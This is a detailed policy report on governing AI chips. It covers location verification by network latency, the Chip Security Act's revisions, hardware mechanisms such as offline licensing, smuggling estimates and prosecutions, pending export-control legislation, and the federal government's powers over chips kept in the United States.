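The check is harder near a border. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a landmark on the Taiwanese coast there would need a reply in under 0.9 milliseconds to rule out the mainland. That time includes how long the chip takes to sign the reply, and each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark.

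Several landmarks can narrow the area by combining their distance limits. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical proposal, suggests that each landmark send about 20 pings and keep the fastest, since congestion only slows a reply. The landmarks would also ping each other to learn how delay relates to distance on local networks. The resulting estimates are tighter than limits based on the speed of light, but they are statistical and sometimes wrong, so the proposal would flag a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days.

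GPS would be more precise, but satellite signals are easy to fake and, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out, often can't get through a data centre's walls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that newer satellite services with authenticated signals, such as one from Europe's Galileo system, may be harder to fake. These services could help near borders if owners agreed to install antennas.

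### Accuracy, cost and blind spots

Most published accuracy figures come from ordinary machines on the internet. According to the unsigned proposal, Kohls and Diaz (2022) located machines in Europe to within about 100 kilometres using 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues (2024) achieved similar precision in the United States using 450. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the IAPS paper in which Brass and Aarne argued for the method, gives a wider range of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the algorithm and the network. Accuracy of 100 kilometres is enough to tell Malaysia from China. But in countries with less developed networks, domestic traffic sometimes travels through a foreign hub, which could make an honest owner's chips look suspicious.

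Researchers have also tried the method on H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration using servers from Google's cloud, though it gives no accuracy figure. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call the prototype "rudimentary". The prototype shows that the chip can perform its role in the method, but not how well a worldwide system would work.

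The cost is low compared with the price of the chips. IAPS estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and that the 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The higher figure would buy about 370 H100s. IAPS's estimate has risen considerably since 2024, when it expected the whole system to cost less than $1 million over several years.

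The method works only when a chip is running and connected, so it can't detect diversion during shipping or from a warehouse. It can't locate a chip that has never replied, and the regulator needs another record to know that the chip should be replying. It also wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, because the chips are where they should be.

Tampering is another risk, because the check locates the secret key rather than the chip itself, and someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. The method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

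Inspections have weaknesses too. In 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro, alleging that they had smuggled servers to China and put non-working replicas with the right serial-number stickers in their place. Such replicas might fool an inspector, but they can't sign a challenge. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, concludes that the best system would combine pings with physical inspections to follow up on leads. According to the paper, this would likely help enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. Avellar and Grunewald, however, rate its effectiveness as high.

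IAPS estimates that the system could be ready in six months, according to Transformer, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years. The estimates probably differ partly because they assume different adversaries. A firmware update may be enough against commercial smugglers, but an international agreement has to work against governments, and the H100's firmware protections are probably not strong enough for that, according to the 2025 paper.

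### The Chip Security Act since May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties followed with a matching bill, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). That July the White House's AI Action Plan also called for exploring location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised bill unanimously in March 2026, and in June Representative Bill Huizenga offered another revision as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

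The table compares the May 2025 House bill, the counterpart of the U.S. Senate bill, with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | A mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted the chip |
| Accepted methods | Any feasible technique for verifying location | Audits, attestations, pings, or others that Commerce approves |
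| Deadline | 180 days | Final rule within one year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Mandatory for licence holders | Commerce may require them |
| Later additions | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver | None | If the rules unduly burden US competitiveness, among other conditions |

The later text is weaker in most respects. Commerce could accept an attestation, a signed statement that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps secure control of them. A company like Microsoft might therefore never have to ping the chips in its foreign data centres. This concession is reasonable because smugglers are more likely to use obscure resellers. Commerce could also set stricter requirements for some regions and companies than for others.

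A change in wording could greatly weaken the verification requirement. The March version, as Rehman quotes it, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires it only as far as is consistent with recommendations that Commerce would send to Congress within 210 days. If the department disliked the policy, it could reduce its own obligations by recommending very little. Rehman also objects that the audits are "periodic" rather than random, which would give owners time to prepare.

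Both versions would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The June text goes further by letting it demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chips, whereas the 2025 bill covered only companies with an export licence or other authorisation. This would amount to a registry of exported chips, if Commerce chose to build one. (The June text doesn't apply to chips inside the United States.)

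The June text also includes language to reassure the industry about control. Nothing in the text "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or mechanisms that hinder how a chip works, such as a kill switch (a remote off-switch) or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). Commerce doesn't have to impose these measures, but this language doesn't ban it from doing so. Whether it could would depend on its other powers, including the section that lets it require "enhanced" mechanisms later. Congress could settle the matter by writing "the Secretary may not require".

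By July the Senate's defence bill was expected to include the Act too, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The December House bill includes a version of the Act, but its terms may differ from those in June.

### The dispute over feasibility and backdoors

The semiconductor industry has opposed the Act mainly by arguing that the technology isn't ready. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, and other trade groups asked the House committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the SIA called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

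In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing location checks based on how long signals take to travel between a chip and Nvidia's servers, starting with its Blackwell chips. A smuggler could decline to use the software, but the checks rely on essentially the same measurement that supporters of the Act want.

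Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former particle physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia went further in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. This is one side's recollection of a private conversation, but it fits with what Nvidia has said publicly. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

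The complaint that the technology is "untested" is fairer, at least for a system that has to work worldwide and withstand attempts to defeat it. The Action Fund calls the industry's demand a Catch-22, because the trade groups want proof at global scale before anyone deploys the system that widely. A phased start would avoid this problem. CSET recommends letting each company choose its own method during a test period, after which BIS could mandate whatever worked. The June text leaves room for this approach.

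Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking can't work at scale, because chips sit inside servers in opaque facilities and their location means little without context. The example of rented chips in Malaysia shows that the point about context is right, but the point about opaque facilities is weaker. Landmarks can check a chip's location without any information about the building, as long as the owner lets the chip's replies through the firewall.

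The most serious objection is about security and trust. Any function that answers outside servers gives attackers a new target, and foreign customers may suspect that it does more than Washington admits. In July 2025 China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator's claim that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways in) and that adding them would be a bad idea. If customers stop believing that, some may turn to Huawei, though in 2025 Transformer judged Chinese chips far behind in quality and scale.

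Supporters answer that a ping reveals little beyond which chip replied and roughly how far it is from the landmark. It doesn't expose the owner's data and can't change what the chip does. IAPS describes the system as a way for owners to make claims that others can verify, rather than a way to spy on them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that could reveal even less, in which the hardware would measure its own distance from a landmark and report only that it is somewhere permitted.

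This is a good answer for pings alone, but it is less convincing as a promise about the future, because some of the same advocates have discussed going further. IAPS's 2024 paper suggests that regulators could later disable or slow chips whose location they can't verify, and the unsigned proposal includes a similar idea. Foster's original plan, which Reuters reported before the bill was introduced, would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. A foreign customer who reads these documents has some reason to see location checks as a first step toward such controls. A clear statutory ban on remote disabling would reassure that customer more than another statement from Nvidia, but it would also rule out the strongest ways of enforcing export controls.

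### Checking what a chip has computed

Hardware-enabled mechanisms, meaning functions in a chip or its firmware that report or limit its use, could in principle do much more than locate the chip. Aarne, Fist and Withers made the general case for them in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), arguing that much of the necessary technology is already in everyday use. An iPhone's hardware blocks unauthorised software, for example, and Google uses security chips to check that its servers haven't been compromised. They cautioned that these features need to be much harder to defeat before a government could rely on them against a determined adversary.

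The best-known plan for checking workloads is Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from DeepMind. Its purpose is to let an inspector confirm that nobody has used a large number of chips for a forbidden training run, without seeing the developer's model or data. It has three parts:

1. From time to time, each chip's firmware takes a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and logs a hash of them. A hash is a short string of characters that identifies the weights without revealing them.
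2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the model along the way. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer has to produce the transcript that explains it. Rerunning a few randomly chosen stretches of the training, on computers that both sides trust, shows whether the transcript is genuine.
3. Authorities keep a chip registry, so that nobody can build up a large stock outside the system.

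Random sampling works here as it does for a registry. Suppose an owner has a million H100s and secretly uses 32,000 of them for the 90-day run of 10^26 operations. If inspectors check 93 chips at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one from the hidden run. If that chip logged at least one snapshot during the 90 days, the snapshot's hash would match none of the declared runs.

The transcript is the hard part because inspectors need to be sure that a developer can't invent a plausible history for a model afterwards. Shavit treated this as an open research problem. Rerunning a training step on different hardware can also give slightly different numbers because of rounding, so an exact match may not be possible. The H100 can sign a statement about its identity and the firmware it is running, but that statement doesn't give inspectors a trustworthy account of three months' work.

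The May 2025 version of the Chip Security Act would have had Commerce study "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. The June 2026 text mentions neither. Commerce could still study them, since the text lets it study any other method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, but Congress would no longer specifically ask it to.

### Limiting clusters and licensing use

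Some designs would restrict a chip instead of reporting on it. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that often advises the government, examined two in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). They aimed partly to loosen export controls, since a chip with reliable built-in limits might be safe to sell where an ordinary chip isn't.

One design, called a "fixed set", would let a chip use its fast links only with a set group of other chips. Before opening a link, the chip would check that the other chip belonged to the group. The buyer could still run finished models, which doesn't take a large cluster, but couldn't combine many groups into one efficient training cluster. At 40% utilisation, a group of 256 H100s would need about 31 years to reach 10^26 operations. The protection would weaken if developers learned to train well across slow connections.

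Under the other design, "offline licensing", the regulator would issue a signed digital licence for a certain amount of use, and the owner would load it onto the chip, which wouldn't need an internet connection. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop working or slow down until the owner loaded another. Each licence could, for instance, last an H100 about 90 days.

Licensing would solve the biggest problem with pings, which is that a smuggled chip keeps working even if it doesn't respond to them. A smuggled chip that needed a licence would become useless within months. But licensing is also effectively an off-switch. If the licensing office lost its signing key, suffered a cyberattack or fell behind on renewals, honest customers' data centres could shut down. A foreign government would have to consider that Washington might withhold licences in a trade dispute. Foster told MIT Technology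 Review that he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, which a system would verify before a chip could connect. That bill would bring the argument over kill switches back to Congress and intensify it.

The most ambitious recent proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It would put a separate processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor would monitor the chip's use and enforce rules the parties had agreed on, such as a limit on training compute. Its design would be open so that rival governments could check it for backdoors, and the parties could update the rules later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a strong version would make location checks unnecessary, because the rules would be enforced wherever the chip was.

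| Mechanism | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location check | Show that a chip is within some distance of a landmark | Working prototype on H100s; optional software from Nvidia |
| Workload records | Let inspectors confirm which training runs used a chip | Research design; proving that transcripts are genuine is unsolved |
| Fixed set | Keep chips from joining large clusters | Design; needs stronger protection against tampering |
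| Offline licensing | Stop or slow a chip when its licence runs out | Design; needs secure firmware, and probably new hardware against capable adversaries |
| FlexHEG | Enforce agreed rules on the chip itself | Proposal; needs new hardware |

Everything below the first row would help mainly with future chips. Owners could refuse a firmware update that restricted their existing chips, and adding sealed enclosures to millions of chips already in service would be unreasonably expensive.

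All of these mechanisms also have to work when the owner can take the chip apart. The protection is strong enough if defeating it costs more than the chip is worth, because a smuggler will then give up. A single H100 is worth around $34,000, but a method that worked on thousands of chips at once could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Both versions of the Chip Security Act would require Commerce to estimate, for each mechanism it studies, how much it would cost to defeat at scale.

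## How well have the existing controls on chip exports worked?

Export controls are the only federal rules that already govern AI chips, so their mixed record is the best available evidence of what chip oversight can achieve. Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, probably in large part because of the controls. But perhaps a third of China's compute arrived illegally, and the federal government has repeatedly changed its policy on which chips China may buy.

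### How a licence works

To sell a chip abroad, an exporter looks up the chip's ECCN and checks it against the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If that combination needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, giving the quantity, the value and the parties to the deal. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can also review the application, and a committee of the four agencies considers any disagreements. Reviewers start from a policy set in BIS's rules. Under a "presumption of denial", the exporter needs an unusually good reason for approval, while "case-by-case review" leaves officials freer to decide.

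A licence can carry conditions, and the controls still apply to the chip after the sale. Sending it on to another country, or sometimes to another company in the same country, can require a separate licence. BIS can also carry out an end-use check, visiting the buyer to see whether the chip is where it should be.

BIS receives an application only when the rules require a licence. Under the 2023 rules, an American company could generally sell H100s to a Malaysian company without one, so no official reviewed the deal beforehand. The seller still had to refuse if it knew that the chips were going on to China. That left much of the investigating to a company that wanted to make the sale.

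### From a ban to a quota

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to China, with a presumption of denial. For the next year Nvidia could still lawfully sell China the A800 and H800, which it had modified to comply with the rule. In October 2023 BIS restricted those chips too. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

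The broadest version of the controls, the "diffusion rule", came in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with exceptions for 18 close allies. Most other countries would each have had an allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with ways for trusted companies to exceed it. On 13 May, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so the allowances never applied.

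Policy toward China itself then reversed twice in a year. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025, agreed to license it in July, and arranged in August to take 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump announced that China could buy the much faster H200. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 with its rule on case-by-case review.

That rule limits volume as well as performance. A manufacturer can ship China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to American customers. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this could allow exports of up to one million chips. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a CNAS estimate of 900,000. Both figures are ceilings, and actual sales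 depend on licences and on whether Chinese companies buy.

The post doubts that BIS has the resources, or the legal reach inside China, to enforce the rule's conditions. It also calls the legal basis for the government's 25% charge on the chips debatable.

### How many chips reached China anyway

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and estimates of their number have risen sharply. CNAS (2023) forecast that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. It simulated the two smuggling routes it thought most likely, assuming BIS's enforcement funding stayed about the same.

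Less than two years later, Grunewald and Fist estimated in CNAS (2025) that the number for 2024 alone was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. They used a probabilistic model based on press reports and other public evidence. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the paper calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers can easily exaggerate their stock, and two sellers may advertise the same chips.

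Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the highest estimates of chip smuggling. Indictments and investigative reporting pointed to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI gives a median estimate of 660,000 for the true total, with 90% confidence that it lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The low end assumes that court cases and news stories have already revealed almost every smuggled chip, which seems unlikely. The high end depends heavily on a judgment about how much smuggling has gone undetected.

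Trade statistics provide separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' trade figures can also disagree for legitimate reasons, such as how each records goods that pass through a third country, so the gap supports the claim that chips were smuggled but doesn't establish how many.

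| Source | Period | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | Each year, as a forecast | Thousands to tens of thousands of chips | Simulations |
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median about 140,000 | Press reports, marketplace listings, model |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 | Indictments, reporting, allowance for undetected cases |
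| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 2024–25, Malaysia only | More than $3 billion | Mismatched trade records |

The rows aren't exactly comparable because one new chip can equal several H100s, so a total in H100-equivalents can exceed the number of chips. Even so, a single year's smuggling probably exceeded what CNAS had expected in 2023, perhaps several times over.

In September, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, concluded that restricted Nvidia chips were still likely reaching Chinese users, including universities. It based this on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company data.

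### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

In the largest public case, prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro in March 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The indictment alleges that at least $510 million of these servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

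For a sense of scale, $2.5 billion would buy about 74,000 H100s at their release price, more than twice as many as the 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs. (Servers contain other expensive parts, and some may have held newer chips, so the real number could be quite different.)

On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao, and tied the case to Megaspeed, the Singapore-based data-centre company. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. Prosecutors have charged neither Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful, nor Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals". One defendant pleaded guilty in October, another has pleaded not guilty, and two are fugitives. Nvidia has delayed a quarterly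 filing while it looks into possible export violations, and its chief executive has faced questions in Congress about ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

Enforcement has been slow. American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. The $510 million of servers allegedly left in spring 2025, the first charges came about ten months later, and no court can order the chips back from China. Conspiring to violate export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, but two of the four men are out of reach.

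Some smuggling attempts fail. In a separate case, charged within two weeks of the March one, prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send servers with Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia told CRN, in *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, that the buyers hadn't passed its checks and had received no GPUs, which it took as proof that its checks work well. If Nvidia's account is right, the checks worked in that case, but the Super Micro indictment describes false records that allegedly got billions of dollars of orders past a manufacturer's compliance team. Company checks seem much better at stopping careless buyers than buyers with inside help.

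### What BIS has to work with

BIS is a small agency for this job. In 2024 it had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 staff, and it controlled exports of many goods besides chips, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The servers in those few weeks of 2025 were worth more than two and a half times that budget.

The agency has typically completed a little over 1,000 end-use checks a year, across all products and countries. In 2024 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, who could visit only a fraction of the region's buyers. Prosecutors say that the Super Micro defendants prepared replica servers for a Commerce Department inspection.

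The existing controls are a poor test of whether Washington could track chips with better funding, because they have so few inspectors and no advance review of sales to some of the most important transit countries. Their record is good evidence that writing a rule without paying for enforcement doesn't work. That bears directly on S.5616, which authorises a one-off $50 million.

### The effect on Chinese compute and models

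Epoch AI reports that the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents documented as smuggled into China equal about a quarter of what the country acquired legally or made itself, which puts that legal supply at around 1.2 million. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled gives a rough total of 1.9 million. Smuggling would then account for about 35% of the total, or between a fifth and well over half across Epoch AI's range.

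China as a whole therefore had about a quarter more compute at the end of 2025 than Colossus 2 alone has in late 2026. Export controls aren't the only reason for that gap, since American companies have also spent much more on data centres. Still, Chinese buyers wouldn't take the legal risk of smuggling on this scale if they could get enough good chips another way.

Any estimate of China's total compute is uncertain. H100-equivalents, the unit that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses, measure only peak speed. China bought many H20s legally, so the total probably understates its capacity for inference. ChinaTalk also argues that the US government can't know how China uses its compute without something like a know-your-customer scheme.

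Permitting H200 sales could add more to China's AI computing power than smuggling has. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, so 900,000 of them would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025 and increase China's total by nearly half.

The effect on models is harder to see. In late 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula, six operations per active parameter per token, puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Grok-3, released two months later, used at least 30 times as much compute, but V3 was close to the best American models at the time on many tests.

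People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Critics say the controls failed, because a lab with 2,048 deliberately weakened chips came close to the frontier. Defenders point out that those chips were legal when Nvidia sold them, and that DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's engineers also had to write special software to get around the H800's slow links. The defenders explain cause and effect better, because a company wouldn't do that work if it could buy faster links. But controls can slow a rival's developers without keeping their models weak. MIRI's estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause implies that the American lead was modest in late 2025, after three years of controls.

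The controls have restricted quantity much more clearly than quality. The number of chips still limits how many experiments a developer can run and how many users it can serve. How far better algorithms can make up for fewer chips is a separate question that also matters for domestic oversight.

### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

The industry complains mainly that the controls give a huge market to Chinese competitors. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in 2025, mostly for H20 chips it could no longer sell. If China bought 900,000 H200s at the H100's release price, the sales would total roughly $30 billion. Nvidia argues that such revenue pays for research that keeps American chips ahead, and that Chinese customers who can't buy from it will buy from Huawei, helping Huawei to improve.

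The revenue argument is weakest when chips are scarce. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a ban on sales to China changes who gets the chips more than how much Nvidia earns. Whether an H200 for China means one fewer chip for an American customer depends on what limits production. Older chips may use factory lines that newer ones don't need, but both use high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies supply in volume.

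The argument about substitution is more serious, and the evidence is mixed. When the United States agreed to license the H20 again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, which suggests that the Chinese government wants domestic chips whether or not American ones are for sale. But the controls may have strengthened that preference, since a customer that a foreign government has cut off once has good reason to avoid depending on it again, and reversing them wouldn't necessarily restore the market. More orders also may not help Huawei much in the short run if controls on chipmaking tools limit how many chips its suppliers can make.

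The Senate text of the AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones. The department would also have to estimate, as far as feasible, what AI capabilities China would have if it relied entirely on its own chips and tools. These are the right questions, but a department with a settled policy may reach answers that support that policy.

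### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress has moved toward writing the controls into statute. In July supporters pushed to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill, and China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its first version of the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before. Both disputes were mainly about the war in Iran rather than chips.

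The final House text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, runs to more than 4,000 pages and contains the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. The bill had not passed by 9 December, when The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the three measures within days. Last year Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful effort to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill.

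The AI OVERWATCH Act would take some discretion away from the administration. The Senate version of April 2026 works as follows:

- BIS would need to license each export of a covered chip to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to a company based there or with its ultimate parent there. It couldn't issue a general licence covering many sales.
- BIS would have to refuse every licence for the faster "restricted" chips.
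- For other covered chips, BIS would send two congressional committees the application at least 30 days before approving it. Officials would have to certify, among other things, that the sale wouldn't help the buyer's military or reduce the supply of chips to Americans.
- Existing licences would end. BIS would refuse new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department had sent Congress a national AI strategy.

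The April text gives Congress advance notice of chip sales. To stop a sale, Congress would have to pass an ordinary law within 30 days, which the President could veto. The notices would still tell members how many chips were going to whom, which is more than Congress now learns routinely.

The same text loosens some controls. American companies that met security standards could send covered chips to their own data centres in many countries without a licence. They would have to keep most of their computing power in the United States, check their customers, and pass an annual audit or sign an attestation. This would let BIS spend more of its limited staff time on riskier buyers.

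The defence bill's version seems to differ on the fastest chips. Shepardson and Freifeld quote Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, as saying it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for the next 18 months. The Business Times gives the period as at least 18 months. The April bill would have banned Blackwell data-centre chips such as the B200 with no end date, because the B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, well above that bill's limit of 21,000. An 18-month ban starting in December 2026 would run until the middle of 2028. By then Blackwell will be two generations old if Nvidia keeps to its usual pace, but at 4-bit precision it would still be several times as fast as anything the January rule allows China to buy.

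The H200 may matter more in the meantime. If the final law terminates existing licences, as the April bill would, the H200 sales that BIS began permitting in January would stop, at least for a while. If the law bans only Blackwell chips, China could still buy several hundred thousand H200s.

The MATCH Act would push allied governments to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Export law already covers some foreign products made with American technology, which gives Washington influence over companies such as ASML. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the act, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today.

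Controls on chipmaking tools are easier to enforce than controls on chips in that the tools are much harder to divert. A lithography machine is enormous, needs regular servicing by its manufacturer, and comes from one of a handful of companies. But tool controls depend more on other governments. The Dutch and Japanese governments will have less reason to cooperate if they think Washington is sacrificing their companies' sales while licensing Nvidia's.

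## What power does the government have over chips that stay in the United States?

BIS keeps its authority over an AI chip after the chip leaves the country, even when it is resold. But if an American company buys 50,000 chips and installs them in Texas, no general federal rule requires the buyer or the seller to tell the government. The President could demand some of this information under existing laws, but a lasting system of reports and inspections would require a new law.

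Most of the world's AI hardware is probably in the United States. A 2025 Epoch AI study of large AI clusters put about three-quarters of their combined performance there and 15% in China. It covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total, so the true shares could be quite different.

### Where export law stops

BIS's chip rules are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers". The act defines an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within a foreign country, so the term doesn't include a sale from Virginia to Ohio. The act also treats giving certain technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but letting that person run a program on an American chip generally doesn't count.

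A domestic seller breaks the law if it knowingly supplies a smuggler, but a smuggler can deceive the seller. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced cases involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that the defendants had exported or tried to export. Prosecutors alleged that straw buyers claimed the chips were for American customers, and that workers then relabelled the chips in American warehouses. The gap in domestic oversight therefore weakens the export controls too, since a smuggler who buys chips in the United States doesn't need a licence until they are about to leave the country.

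S.5616 would have closed little of this gap. Its customer checks applied just to foreign persons, so the only hardware duty on American owners was to report very large data centres. The bill also gave the new office no express power to inspect those data centres or audit chip sellers. It mentioned ways to "verify" compliance only for the cybersecurity standards that model developers had to follow.

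The June 2026 Chip Security text has even less to do with domestic chips. Its requirements apply to chips going to a foreign country or changing hands within one. A clause in the U.S. House of Representatives text states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to apply any of these requirements to chips in the United States. This clause is only an instruction on how to read the text, although people often describe it as a ban on domestic use. Another clause preserves whatever powers Commerce has under other laws. But the text doesn't grant any domestic power either, so the practical result is much the same as a ban. Commerce could use it to make Nvidia identify the user of a chip in Malaysia, but would need some other law to do the same for a chip in Ohio.

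### Powers the President already has

The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 is the most useful existing law for gathering information. Section 705 lets the President demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when needed to administer the act. BIS already uses it to survey American chip companies, and Biden's 2023 executive order used the act to require reports on training runs and computing clusters. A President could probably reinstate those requirements without Congress.

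The next President could also cancel them, as Trump did in January 2025. Congress renews most of the act for only a few years at a time, so the power itself can lapse. The maximum penalty for refusing is a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the fine is trivial for a company with a billion dollars of chips. A company could also argue in court that permanent monitoring of commercial AI goes beyond administering a law about defence supplies. That argument has some chance, although the act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure.

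The same act lets the President direct scarce materials toward defence needs. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce and critical to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. This power suits shortages, and using it to keep chips from an American developer whose models seem dangerous would be hard to justify under the act.

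**Emergency economic powers** are stronger but apply mainly to foreigners. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a President who has declared an emergency investigate, regulate or block dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The emergency must arise from a threat that comes largely from abroad. Trump's 2021 order on cloud customers rests on this law. The government could probably use it against a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, even through a Delaware subsidiary, because the law covers foreign interests in property as well as formal ownership. It gives the government little power over an American developer training on its own chips. Courts have also become less willing to read the law broadly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that it doesn't authorise tariffs.

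**Conditions on federal benefits** avoid some of these problems because companies agree to them. The government could lease land for a data centre on condition that the tenant reports its chips and admits inspectors. In January 2025 Biden ordered agencies to offer AI developers federal sites with security conditions attached. Trump revoked that order in July but kept offering land. The federal government also sells electricity through bodies such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the Memphis utility serving the first Colossus site. But a developer can avoid such conditions by building on private land and buying power from a state-regulated utility.

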